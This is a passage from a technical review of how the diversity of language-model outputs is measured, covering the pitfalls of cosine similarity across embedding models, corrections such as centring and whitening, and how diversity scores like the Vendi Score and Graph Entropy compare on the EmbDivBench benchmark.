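Word counts can also agree with one another because they share a weakness, which is their sensitivity to text length. Scores of the Distinct type were all highly correlated with length. StableLM, which wrote the longest summaries at 133 words on average, scored as the least diverse model on nearly every measure for the first collection. Shaib and colleagues then cut every summary to the length of the shortest one for the same article. StableLM's compression ratio, which is higher for more repetitive text, fell from 2.72 to 2.39, while Llama-2's rose from 2.54 to 2.96, making Llama-2 the most repetitive model by a wide margin. Before the cut, the full news articles had scored as more repetitive than journalists' short summaries of them, at 2.62 against 2.28. Afterward they were almost level, at 2.27 and 2.19.

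Cutting texts to the same length discards any repetition late in a text, and anyone who adds a new model to the comparison may have to cut and score everything again. Shaib and colleagues recommend reporting the compression ratio, the repetition of four-word runs across texts and Self-BLEU, always alongside the average length. They collected no human ratings, so their results show which word-count measures duplicate each other but not which ones match readers' judgments.

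## Why a cosine value has no fixed meaning

The tests against human ratings asked only whether a measure puts more varied answer sets above less varied ones. They leave open what any particular cosine means, and different embedding models can give the same two texts very different values. A user called karmiq, in *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compared the word "cat" with three other words in two multilingual models:

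| Pair | multilingual-e5-base | a MiniLM model |
|---|---|---|
| cat and mouse | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| cat and house | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| cat and clock | 0.87 | 0.04 |

Both models put the pairs in the same order, but one minus the average cosine is 0.12 in the E5 model and 0.79 in the MiniLM model. Someone who saw only the 0.12 might think the words were near-synonyms. Mean pairwise similarity and the Vendi Score use the cosine values, not just their order, so this difference affects their results.

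### Rescaling that leaves every prediction unchanged

Cosine similarity depends on the scale of each coordinate of the vectors, and sometimes nothing in training fixes that scale. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved this for *matrix factorisation*, a kind of model that recommends products. Suppose a streaming service records who watched what in a table X, with one row per viewer and one column per film. The model learns two matrices, A and B, so that XABᵀ approximates X. Each row of B is a film's vector and each row of XA is a viewer's vector. The model predicts a viewer's interest in a film from the dot product of their vectors, which is the numerator of the cosine formula. Training doesn't use cosines, but people often compute them afterward to find similar films.

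During training, a penalty keeps the numbers small while the predictions move toward X. Steck and colleagues compare two common penalties. With ‖M‖² for the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M, and λ for the strength of the penalty, the quantities to minimise are

Penalty on the product: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

Separate penalties: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

The proof applies when the penalty is on the product ABᵀ. Let D be an invertible diagonal matrix, which stretches each coordinate by its own factor. Replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged, since ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ. The quantity to minimise depends on A and B only through this product, so its value and every prediction stay the same. But the dot products between films change from BBᵀ to BD⁻²Bᵀ, and the cosines change with them. Every choice of D fits the data equally well, so the data can't determine which cosines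 are right.

Suppose two films have vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and two viewers have vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1). The predictions, which are dot products, are 3 and 1 for the first viewer and 1 and 3 for the second. The cosine between the films is 0. Doubling the first coordinate of both films and halving it for both viewers changes the films to (2, 1) and (2, −1) and the viewers to (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predictions stay the same, but the cosine between the films becomes (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. In general, multiplying the films' first coordinate by c and dividing the viewers' by c gives a cosine of (c² − 1)/(c² + 1), which can take any value between −1 and 1. For example, it is 0.8 when c = 3 and −0.6 when c = 1/2.

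Dividing each vector by its length doesn't undo the stretch, because cosine already includes that division and the stretch still changes the cosine values. Rotating all the vectors together also leaves the predictions unchanged, but it doesn't affect cosine values because it preserves angles.

The separate penalties do fix the scale, so training settles on one answer. In the example, the squared entries of the viewers' and films' vectors add up to 14 both before and after the doubling. Stretching the films by √2 instead lowers the total to 12, the minimum for these predictions, and gives a cosine of 1/3. Steck and colleagues call it an open question whether this solution gives the best similarities in practice. The penalties are meant to keep the numbers small and were not chosen with the similarity of films in mind.

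The result is most extreme when the vectors have as many coordinates as there are films. One permitted choice of D then makes the cosine between any two different films exactly 0, while another gives ordinary-looking similarities from the same trained model. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, with vectors of 50 coordinates, and the item similarities looked very different under three moderate choices of D. The penalty on the product is a reasonable choice, since earlier work had found that models trained with it predict held-out data better than models trained with the separate penalties.

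### Which text models this applies to

Steck and colleagues proved their result for linear models only. They expect similar or worse trouble in deep networks, where several kinds of penalty act on different layers, but don't demonstrate it. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the more general point that any invertible linear change to a set of vectors preserves the information in them but can change their cosines. Whether such a change leaves the training loss unchanged depends on how training uses the vectors.

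*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues that the freedom to stretch the vectors disappears if training requires them to have length 1, because a stretch would break that requirement. Normalising only after training is too late, because the arbitrary stretch is already in the vectors. Bouhsine presents this as a correction to Steck and colleagues, but they had also blamed the free scale rather than cosine itself, and had proposed training with cosine as a remedy.

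Bouhsine's proof has a gap. At length 1, the two films above are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Scaling the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 turns them into (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). These still have length 1, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5, and the viewers' vectors can be rescaled to compensate because the requirement does not cover them. The conclusion usually still holds because real data contain many items. Each item adds an equation that the scaling factors must satisfy, and with enough items in varied directions, only factors of 1 satisfy them all.

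Many text models are trained to minimise a loss calculated from the cosines, so a stretch that changes the cosines generally changes the loss too. Reimers and Gurevych, however, trained Sentence-BERT with a classifier that receives *u*, *v* and |*u* − *v*|, but no cosine. If one coordinate doubles in every vector, it doubles in |*u* − *v*| as well, and the classifier can cancel the change by halving its weights for that coordinate. In principle, Sentence-BERT therefore has the same free scale as the film model. Its cosines still track human ratings fairly well, so a scale that the loss doesn't determine can work well in practice.

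Putting cosine in the loss doesn't necessarily give its values a meaning either. Most recent embedding models use a *contrastive* loss such as InfoNCE. For a text *a* with a matching text *p* and a batch of other texts, the loss is

−log( exp(cos(a, p)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(a, x)/τ) ), summed over *p* and all the other texts *x*

where τ is a number called the temperature, unrelated to the temperature that controls random word choice. Add 0.3 to every cosine in this formula. The top and the bottom of the fraction grow by the same factor, and the loss stays the same. It depends only on the gaps between cosines, so a model can do well on it whether unrelated texts score 0 or 0.7.

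The developer of the E5 models, replying to karmiq, attributed the high values to a training temperature of 0.01, compared with a default of 0.05 in the library that trained the MiniLM model. Training divides cosines by the temperature, so a temperature of 0.01 magnifies the gaps between them a hundredfold, and small gaps are enough to tell texts apart. According to Hugging Face's *E5-large* page, cosines for that model normally range from 0.7 to 1.0, and only their relative order matters. That is true for search, where the task is to find the closest document, but a diversity score averages the cosines, so their level matters.

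Reimers and Gurevych's other recipe trains the cosine to match human similarity scores. A cosine of 0.8 then means what the raters meant by 0.8, at least for pairs like the ones they rated.

### A component that all texts share

Researchers had noticed high cosines between unrelated texts before contrastive models became common. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the average cosine between randomly chosen words inside the language models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, this average would be 0. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in the middle layers and rose almost to 1 in the last layer. This uneven spread of directions is called *anisotropy*.

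Anisotropy can reverse what a cosine seems to show. If the vectors of one word in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95, and those of random words average 0.99, the word's own vectors are less alike than those of random words. Without that comparison, 0.95 would suggest that the word has nearly the same vector in every sentence. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average for random words, the baseline, from every measurement.

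A shared component is enough to produce the effect. Take two unrelated vectors of length 1, at right angles to each other, and add to both the same vector of length 1.5, at right angles to each of them. Their dot product goes from 0 to 1.5² = 2.25, and the square of each length goes from 1 to 3.25. The cosine is now 2.25/3.25 ≈ 0.69, although nothing about the texts has changed. In general, a shared component of length m turns a cosine of s into

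(s + m²) / (1 + m²)

With m = 1.5, an original cosine of 0 becomes 0.69, 0.5 becomes 0.85, and 1 stays 1. The new range, 0.69 to 1, is close to the range on the E5-large page. This narrowing does the model little harm at a temperature of 0.01. The gap between 0 and 0.5 shrinks to 0.154, but dividing it by 0.01 gives 15.4, which is more than the 10 that the original gap gives at a temperature of 0.05. This explains how a model can rank texts well within a narrow range, but not why training produces one.

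Embeddings from current models share a common component. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) averaged each model's embeddings of 100,000 English Wikipedia sentences. The average vector would have a length near 0 if the embeddings pointed evenly in all directions. Across 38 models, its length ranged from 0.19 to 0.86. For embeddings of length 1, the expected cosine of two random texts is the square of the average vector's length, so this value ranges from about 0.04 to 0.74.

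The baseline can also change within one model. Ren and colleagues found that a multilingual E5 model's average vector was nearly the same for English alone as for ten languages. But when they began every sentence with an instruction to classify the text, the average vector's length rose from 0.85 to 0.93, which raises the expected cosine from 0.72 to 0.86. Adding the same instruction to every answer in a set can therefore lower the diversity score even though the answers are the same.

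The table shows how this affects diversity scores for ten unrelated texts, assuming every pair has exactly the average cosine of random pairs. The cosines are measurements from Parupudi (2026), *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Model | Mean cosine of random pairs | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score (maximum 10) |
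|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 1.03 |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| BGE-large | 0.308 | 0.69 | 7.6 |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 0.98 | 9.99 |

Ten unrelated texts can have a Vendi Score of roughly one, three, eight or ten, depending on the embedding model. A score of 3.3 would be about as high as unrelated texts get with E5-large, but would indicate a good deal of repetition with all-mpnet-base.

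### When a few coordinates decide the cosine

A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so each coordinate's contribution can be measured. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured these contributions for 500,000 random pairs of words and word pieces from Wikipedia in four language models with 768-coordinate vectors (GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet). In the eleventh layer of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied 99.6% of the average cosine. In the older word vectors Word2vec and GloVe, no single coordinate dominated.

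A coordinate with the same large value for every word would only raise the baseline cosine. To test whether the dominant coordinates also determine which pairs come out as more similar, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the largest contributor and compared the new cosines with the old ones. In the last layer of XLNet, the new cosines explained only 2.8% of the variation in the old ones, so one coordinate out of 768 had determined almost the whole ranking.

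Those coordinates had little to do with what the models had learned about language. Setting them to zero barely changed the word predictions of XLNet and GPT-2. The coordinates' values depended strongly on whether the word was a full stop or came first in the text. In most layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine between two words in first position was above 0.99.

Even without a dominant coordinate, a cosine can combine several different kinds of similarity. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) transformed GloVe vectors so that many axes had a recognisable theme. The cosine of "ultraviolet" and "light" was 0.485, of which 0.296 came from an axis about the spectrum. The cosine of "ultraviolet" and "spacecraft" was 0.260, of which 0.155 came from an axis about space. Similarly, two answer sets could have the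 same mean similarity because the answers in one share a topic and those in the other share a style.

Cosine also treats common and rare words differently. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, used pairs of sentences that share a word, which experts had marked as having the same sense or different senses in the two sentences. For example, "carry" has different senses in "carry your camping gear" and "Sound carries well over water". Zhou and colleagues tuned a cosine cutoff on BERT's vectors to reproduce the experts' judgments. Among the most frequent tenth of the words, the experts had marked 54% of pairs as the same sense, but the cutoff marked only 25%.

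Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of the vectors. Using ten occurrences each of 39,621 words, they found that the vectors of frequent words spread over a larger region, with a correlation of 0.62 between the region's size and the logarithm of the word's frequency. A simple correction, adding word frequency to a linear formula, barely improved the fit to a second collection of human ratings, raising the share of variation explained from 44.3% to 44.6%. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) still lists frequency bias as a key criticism of cosine.

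All of these results concern vectors for single words, and most come from language models not trained to compare sentences. The results explain why researchers distrust raw language-model vectors, but they don't show that a current embedding model's vectors for whole answers have the same defects.

### Nineteen similarity measures on nineteen models

Parupudi's comparison, published in June 2026, covers both kinds of model. It tests 19 similarity measures on 19 embedding models, from sentence models with 22 million parameters to language models with 7 billion. The seven datasets contain pairs of short texts that people have labelled, for example as paraphrases or with a similarity score. The comparison scores each measure by its rank correlation with these labels.

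The best measure depended on how the variance of the embeddings was distributed. Parupudi called a model crowded if its most variable coordinate accounted for more than 1% of the total variance. Nine models were crowded and ten were well spread.

| | Well-spread models | Crowded models |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of cosine with human labels | 0.602 | 0.324 |
| Average gain of the best alternative | 0.001 | 0.055 |
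| Gain from the rank-based measure | 0.000 | 0.053 |
| Gain from Manhattan distance | −0.001 | 0.028 |

On well-spread models, cosine was as good as any alternative. On crowded models, the strongest measures were the rank-based one and several that add up absolute differences between coordinates, such as Manhattan distance. The best of these beat cosine in 87% of the pairings of a crowded model with a dataset.

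The rank-based measure replaces each entry of a vector by its position when the entries are sorted, then correlates the positions. Consider these three invented vectors:

- u = (100, 3, 1, 2)
- v = (100, 1, 3, 2)
- w = (50, 3, 2, 1)

The cosine is 0.9996 for u and v and 0.9991 for u and w, so v looks closer to u. That difference comes entirely from the first coordinate. The rank correlation is 0.2 for u and v and 0.8 for u and w, so w looks closer, because the first coordinate is the largest in all three vectors and its exact size no longer matters. Manhattan distance also limits the effect of the first coordinate, because it doesn't square that coordinate.

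The share of variance in the top coordinate had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the alternatives' gain over cosine. To test whether concentrated variance caused this gain, Parupudi removed the ten directions along which each model's embeddings varied most. On the crowded models, this raised cosine's average correlation with the labels from 0.324 to 0.417 and eliminated 87% of the alternatives' advantage, while removing ten random directions eliminated only 10%. On the well-spread models, removing the top ten directions lowered cosine's correlation by 0.014, since those directions carry useful information.

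Training usually predicted which group a model belonged to. The exceptions included E5-Mistral, which was crowded despite being trained with a cosine objective, and multilingual BERT, which was well spread without such training. The texts were short and mostly English, and the test compared pairs of texts rather than sets of answers.

E5-large is one of the well-spread models, even though its random pairs have an average cosine of 0.696. Its most variable coordinate holds only 0.2% of the variance. Its text embeddings share a nearly constant component, which raises all the cosines without changing their order. Cosine is therefore the best measure for this model, even though a value of 0.7 has no particular meaning in it. Parupudi's test measures whether pairs are in the right order, so a high score doesn't make the cosine values themselves interpretable.

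### Corrections and their limits

Since the causes are known, researchers have tried to remove them from the vectors. The main corrections are:

- *Centring* subtracts the average embedding of a large collection of texts.
- *Removing the top directions* centres the vectors, then deletes the few directions along which they vary most.
- *Standardising* centres the vectors, then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that no coordinate can dominate through its size.
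- *Whitening* centres the vectors, rotates them to their main directions of variation and rescales each direction to the same variance.

*WhiteningBERT* (2021) defines whitening as (E − m)UD^(−1/2), where E contains the embeddings, m is their average, U contains the main directions, and D contains the variance along each direction. This D is computed from the data and is unrelated to the arbitrary D in the film example.

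In the example with the shared component of length 1.5, centring removes that component and returns the cosine to 0. Centring can't correct for a coordinate that varies a lot. Timkey and van Schijndel found that it brought cosine closer to human ratings of word similarity in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates still largely determined the results. Standardising worked best overall, with exceptions in the early layers of BERT. Removing the top directions generally worked but failed in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2, and the result depended heavily on how many directions they removed.

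Removing the direction of the average vector helps less in models that already compare sentences well. Ren and colleagues tried it on 38 models. Performance on classification tasks rose clearly in 29 and fell clearly in none, but they had deliberately added models with long average vectors, which benefit most. In a smaller comparison of five models, the gain ranged from −0.05 to 0.69 percentage points. The removal can lower the baseline greatly while barely changing performance, as one would expect if the shared component mostly affects the level of the cosines.

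Whitening made all five models worse, by 0.64 to 5.18 points. The largest loss was in a multilingual E5 model that had gained 0.62 points from removing the average direction. Whitening gives a direction with almost no variation the same weight as an important one, which probably amplifies noise. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) also advises against it for classification and conjectures that it works only for models not further trained on sentence pairs. Whitening is an invertible linear change of the kind that *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* describes, so it replaces one scale with another, and the new one may not match what readers mean by similar.

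Every correction that starts with centring also needs a collection of texts to average, and that collection should not be the answer set itself. Centring a set on its own average removes much of the overall similarity that a diversity score is supposed to measure. If the set has only two different answers, subtracting their average from each leaves two vectors that point in exactly opposite directions, so their cosine is −1 whether the answers were paraphrases or had nothing in common. The effect is similar but weaker with more answers.

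Using a separate collection avoids this, but the choice of collection still affects the result. Subtracting the average embedding of Wikipedia sentences removes the component that the model adds to every text. Subtracting the average embedding of several thousand answers to the same prompt also removes their shared topic, so metaphors about time would no longer score as similar merely because they all mention time. The choice depends on whether the shared topic should count as a lack of diversity.

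### Comparing 0.8 across models

In another Hugging Face discussion, *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, GiliGold reported that an E5 model gave a cosine of 0.82 between "ajkshdk" and "here", and 0.75 between a sentence about company profits and one about painting. The E5 developer suggested rescaling each cosine s to 2 × (s − 0.85)/0.3, which maps the range from 0.7 to 1 onto −1 to 1 and keeps the order of the pairs. If every set has the same number of answers, the rescaling also keeps the order of their mean pairwise similarities, because it changes the mean in the same way as each cosine. It may change the order of their Vendi Scores, which aren't linear in the cosines.

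A rough way to compare models is to ask how far a value lies between the baseline b and 1:

(s − b) / (1 − b)

Given the baselines in the table of random pairs, a cosine of 0.8 is 80% of the way from the baseline to 1 in all-mpnet-base, 71% in BGE-large and 34% in E5-large. In GPT-2, 0.8 is below the baseline, so two texts with that cosine are less alike than a random pair.

Versions of the same model can differ almost as much. The documentation for BAAI's embedding model *bge-base-en* (2023) gives a range of about 0.6 to 1 for its cosines and warns that a score above 0.5 doesn't mean two sentences are similar. BAAI released version 1.5 partly to fix this. Ren and colleagues' measurements of the average vector imply a baseline of about 0.67 for the original and 0.35 for version 1.5. A cutoff tuned on the original would therefore be far too strict for version 1.5. BAAI recommends choosing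 a cutoff based on the scores in one's own data, and mentions 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9 as possible values.

Even after adjusting for the baseline, two models can disagree about which of two answer sets is more varied. The adjustment puts unrelated texts at 0 and identical ones at 1, but the values in between still depend on each model's training pairs.

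## Twenty-one ways to summarise the same embeddings

A researcher who has chosen an embedding model still has to turn a table of cosines into one number. Most take the average, which discards the pattern in the table. Compare two sets of ten answers:

- The *two-group set* has five copies of one text and five copies of another, and the cosine between the two texts is 0.64.
- The *spread set* has ten different texts, and every pair has a cosine of 0.80.

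Ten answers make 45 pairs. In the two-group set, 20 pairs are copies with cosine 1 and 25 pairs have cosine 0.64, so the mean cosine is (20 + 16)/45 = 0.80. The spread set has the same mean, although it contains ten distinct answers and the two-group set contains only two.

The Vendi Score, the effective number computed from the eigenvalues of the similarity table, differs between the sets, at 1.60 for the two-group set and 2.38 for the spread set. Both have a largest eigenvalue of 0.82, which reflects what all the answers have in common. The remaining 0.18 is a single eigenvalue in the two-group set and consists of nine eigenvalues of 0.02 in the spread set. Splitting the same weight among more eigenvalues gives a higher entropy and so a higher score.

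### Six formulas on the same two sets

Su and colleagues collected 21 such scores. Their names are a poor guide. "Remote-Clique" is the sum of all pairwise distances in one paper and their mean in another, and the geometric mean of the coordinates' standard deviations goes by both "Diversity" and "Radius". Su and colleagues therefore sort the scores into four families by what the formula computes:

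- *Distance-based* measures combine the pairwise distances directly. Mean pairwise distance averages all of them. *Chamfer distance* takes each answer's distance to its nearest neighbour and averages those.
- *Geometry-based* measures describe the space that the vectors take up. *Cluster Inertia* sorts the vectors into K clusters with a standard program, k-means, and adds up the squared distance from each vector to the centre of its cluster.
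- *Distribution-based* measures treat the set as a distribution and usually compute an entropy or an effective number. The Vendi Score belongs here.
- *Graph-based* measures treat the answers as points joined by links, with the distances as lengths. *Minimum-spanning-tree dispersion* finds the shortest network of links that connects every answer and adds up the lengths. *Graph Entropy* measures how evenly each answer's distances to the others are spread.

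For Graph Entropy, divide each distance from answer i by the total of that answer's distances, which gives shares, then add up the entropies of all the answers:

fᵢⱼ = dᵢⱼ / Σₖ dᵢₖ

Graph Entropy = −Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢⱼ ln fᵢⱼ

The results below for the two sets use one minus the cosine as the distance, except for Cluster Inertia, which uses squared straight-line distance. For vectors of length 1, this equals 2 × (1 − cosine).

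| Measure | Two-group set | Spread set |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Chamfer distance | 0 | 0.20 |
| Minimum-spanning-tree dispersion | 0.36 | 1.80 |
| Cluster Inertia, K = 2 | 0 | 1.60 |
| Graph Entropy | 16.1 | 22.0 |
| Vendi Score | 1.60 | 2.38 |

The spanning tree of the two-group set has eight links of length 0 and one of length 0.36, while that of the spread set has nine links of length 0.20. In the two-group set, each answer has four others at distance 0 and five at distance 0.36, so its entropy is ln 5. In the spread set, each answer is equally distant from the nine others, so its entropy is ln 9.

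### Where the formulas fail

Every alternative in the table ranks the spread set higher, but all of them go wrong in other cases. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) examined 14 measures in *Measuring Diversity* and found a fault in each. For 16 points in a unit square, the mean pairwise distance is highest, at 0.91, when four points are stacked in each corner, while an arrangement that covers the square gets 0.71. Someone who keeps adjusting a prompt to raise this mean may therefore end up with a few extreme answers, each repeated many times.

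An answer with an exact copy adds 0 to the Chamfer distance, so a set of 50 unrelated ideas, each given twice, scores 0, the same as 100 copies of one answer.

The Vendi Score can fall when an answer moves away from the others. Mironov and Prokhorenkova place vectors x, y and z in that order on a circle, with 0.6 radians between x and y and 1.4 between y and z. Moving z another 0.1 radians away lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. The cosine between x and z was already negative, and the score treats vectors that point in opposite directions as if they pointed the same way. Cosines that far below zero are probably rare between answers to one prompt, so this case matters little for text.

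Mironov and Prokhorenkova derive three requirements from such examples. A score should rise when any distance grows and when a different answer replaces a copy, and it should not jump when the distances change slightly. None of the 14 measures meets all three, and mean pairwise distance fails only the one about copies. Mironov and Prokhorenkova construct two measures that meet all three, but these take too long to compute for large sets.

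Graph Entropy is not among the 14. Its weakness is that it divides each distance by the total, which cancels the scale. Ten close paraphrases with every cosine at 0.95 and ten unrelated answers with every cosine at 0 therefore both score 10 × ln 9 ≈ 22.0, the maximum for ten answers. One benefit is that Graph Entropy hardly changes when all embeddings share a component, as in the E5 models, because the component shrinks every distance by about the same factor.

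Limbeck, Andreeva and colleagues, in *Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations*, argue that a score should cover several levels of similarity at once. They turn each distance d into a similarity exp(−t × d), where t works like a zoom setting. Inverting the table of similarities and adding up the entries of the inverse gives an effective number of points, the *magnitude*. For two answers at distance d it is

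2 / (1 + exp(−t × d))

which is close to 1 when t is small, as if the answers were one point seen from far away, and approaches 2 as t grows. Their score, MagArea, is the area under this curve over a range of t.

Limbeck and colleagues also require that adding a copy of an existing answer leaves the score unchanged. The Vendi Score does not meet this requirement. Deleting the repeated river answer from the four metaphors raises the score from 1.60 to 1.67. Sensitivity to copies may be useful for repeated replies from one model, since a researcher usually wants to know how often the model repeats itself.

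### How EmbDivBench works

Counterexamples show that a measure can fail, but not how often it fails on real embeddings, so Su and colleagues built a benchmark called EmbDivBench to find out. It contains sequences of five datasets in which only one of Stirling's three components (variety, balance or disparity) changes. Each dataset has 10,000 items, and each item belongs to a category. For texts, the categories are called topics, and the topics belong to broader domains.

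| Component | What changes over the five levels | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 topics | 10 domains, equal shares |
| Balance | from equal shares to one topic with half the items and four more with 30% | 50 topics, 10 domains |
| Disparity | 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 domains | 50 topics, equal shares |

The number of domains is a stand-in for disparity. When 50 topics share 10 domains, many of them are related, so they should lie closer together than 50 topics that each have their own domain.

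The benchmark has two tiers. The simulated tier contains no text, only random points that Su and colleagues draw in a space of 384 coordinates. The points cluster around topic centres, which themselves cluster around domain centres. The second tier uses sentences from English Wikipedia, labelled by the article's topic. *Anthropology*, for instance, is a topic in the domain *Humanities*. The embedding model is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and the measures use only the vectors.

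A measure's score is the rank correlation between its values and the true order of the five levels, averaged over five random versions of each sequence. With only five levels, the correlation changes in large steps, so even swapping two neighbouring levels lowers it from 1 to 0.9.

### Results on simulated points and on real sentences

On the simulated points, six measures, including mean pairwise distance, had a correlation of at least 0.9 on all three components, with little variation between versions. No measure did that well on the Wikipedia sentences. Mean pairwise distance lost about half of its correlation, and Log-Determinant, which measures the volume that the vectors span, fell from 1.00 to 0.24 on disparity.

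The best measures from each family on Wikipedia, averaged over the three components, were Graph Entropy (0.88), Cluster Inertia (0.85), Chamfer distance (0.82) and the Vendi Score (0.77). Choosing the right formula within a family therefore mattered more than choosing the family.

The mean over all pairs barely changes between 40 topics and 50, partly because almost all of the 50 million pairs compare sentences from different topics in both datasets. When k topics have equal shares, two random sentences come from the same topic with probability of about 1/k, which is 2.5% for 40 topics and 2% for 50. Which topics are in the dataset can easily affect the mean more than this difference does. Chamfer distance depends on the nearest neighbours, which mostly come from the same topic. Going from 10 topics to 50 cuts each topic from 1,000 sentences to 200, so the nearest neighbour tends to be further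 away.

Su and colleagues also found that no measure in either tier tracks one component alone, meaning a correlation of at least 0.9 with that component and between −0.2 and 0.2 with the other two. A higher score alone therefore can't show whether a model gave more ideas, a more even mix of the same ideas, or ideas that lie further apart.

A rank correlation gives full credit for tiny changes as long as they go in the right direction, and this favours Graph Entropy. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026), in *emb-diversity*, present a software package for these measures and try it on 1,000 lines of text from one to four sources:

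| Sources | Vendi Score | Graph Entropy | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 90.1 | 6898.4 | 0.812 |
| News, paper abstracts | 137.6 | 6897.5 | 0.917 |
| News, abstracts, GitHub | 178.8 | 6900.9 | 0.941 |
| News, abstracts, GitHub, YouTube | 202.7 | 6902.2 | 0.952 |

The Vendi Score more than doubles, while Graph Entropy rises by 0.06% after falling slightly when the abstracts are added. The highest possible Graph Entropy for 1,000 lines is 1,000 × ln 999 ≈ 6906.8, and news alone reaches 99.9% of that. Graph Entropy may rank large datasets correctly, but its values are almost no guide to how much more varied one dataset is than another. When nine language researchers tried the software, one complained that the documentation gave little help in deciding whether a difference was meaningful.

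### The ranking under other embedding models

Su and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia test with two much larger models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and E5-Mistral. The families ranked in the same order by average score, with graph-based measures first, then distribution-based, geometry-based and distance-based. Disparity remained the hardest component, and most measures did better with Qwen3 than with MiniLM.

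Individual measures varied more between embedding models. Mean pairwise distance tracked variety and balance poorly in MiniLM's embeddings and fairly well in Qwen3's. In E5-Mistral's, it tracked balance closely but not variety. Graph Entropy's correlation with disparity was 0.80 on MiniLM's embeddings and 0.50 on Qwen3's. Its average across the three models was 0.61, compared with 0.70 for minimum-spanning-tree dispersion.

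Based on these averages, Su and colleagues recommend Chamfer distance or the spanning tree for variety, Graph Entropy for balance and the spanning tree for disparity. For a single overall score, they suggest Graph Entropy, then the Vendi Score. On 10,000 embeddings, the Vendi Score is about 30 times faster to compute than mean pairwise distance, because it can use a 384 × 384 table with a row and column for each coordinate instead of a table with a row and column for each item. MagArea takes 109 times as long as mean pairwise distance.

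Large differences between answer sets can remain when the embedding model changes. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compares ways of getting ideas from Qwen3-8B, a small language model, and reports Vendi Scores from five embedding models. The same method came first under all five, and another was always at or near the bottom. Changing the embedding model is most likely to reorder the middle of the ranking, which was less important to the paper's argument.

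Embedding models can also differ in the kind of similarity they were trained to capture. When Su and colleagues switched to a model trained to recognise writing style, the measures could no longer track the variety of topics. The *emb-diversity* package makes use of this difference. On 826 essays by people and 826 by language models, written to the same prompts, embeddings of meaning gave similar Vendi Scores (89.0 for people and 83.8 for the models) and nearly identical mean pairwise distances (0.825 and 0.824). Embeddings of style gave Vendi Scores of 3.3 for people and 1.57 for the models, and distances of 0.348 and 0.089. The two sets of essays were about equally varied in meaning, but the people's essays were much more varied in style.

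### From Wikipedia sentences to answers

The benchmark's labels are noisy. One of the researchers read 750 sentences and judged that 134 (17.9%) were not about their assigned topic. For example, a sentence about where the engineer Gerhard Fisher studied was labelled *Prisons* because he invented a metal detector that prisons use. Su and colleagues argue that this noise affects all five levels equally and so doesn't change their order. They found no significant trend in the share of wrong labels across levels, but with only 50 sentences per level they were unlikely to detect one. In the variety sequence, the share was 12% at 10 topics and between 20% and 28% at the higher levels.

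The number of domains is also an imperfect stand-in for disparity. *History of mathematics* and *Mathematician* belong to different domains but are close in meaning. This may be one reason every measure did worst on disparity.

A more serious limit for answer sets is that the benchmark uses Wikipedia sentences. Sentences about anthropology and materials science lie much further apart than ten metaphors about time, which share a topic and usually a sentence pattern. Some settings also don't suit small sets. Su and colleagues ran Cluster Inertia with 200 clusters, so each of ten answers would get its own cluster and the score would be 0. Exact copies are common in repeated replies from a model but rare among sentences from separate articles, so the benchmark barely tests Chamfer distance's weakness in handling them.

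The evidence against the mean is also weaker for small sets. Zhang and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4o used sets of four sentences, where the Vendi Score beat the mean cosine by only one to three points. Four sentences form six pairs, which leave less room than 50 million pairs for a pattern that an average could hide.

Some researchers deal with this by reporting several scores for the same answers. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, collected 150 answers to each of 12 creative prompts, such as unusual uses for a shoe, from three commercial language models. Their main measure is mean pairwise distance, and as checks they also report the mean distance to the nearest neighbour, the mean distance to the most central answer, the average link length of the spanning tree and an entropy over clusters of answers. Asking for answers that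 stand out from other likely responses raised the mean pairwise distance by 0.04 to 0.06, depending on the model.

### How the Vendi Score grows with sample size

Mean pairwise distance does have one clear advantage. Its expected value is the same for 10 answers as for 1,000 from the same source. The Vendi Score usually rises as answers are added. Take the spread set again and let it grow, with every new answer at a cosine of 0.80 to all the others:

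| Answers | Mean pairwise similarity | Vendi Score | RKE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 2.38 | 1.48 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 2.85 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 4.09 | 1.55 |
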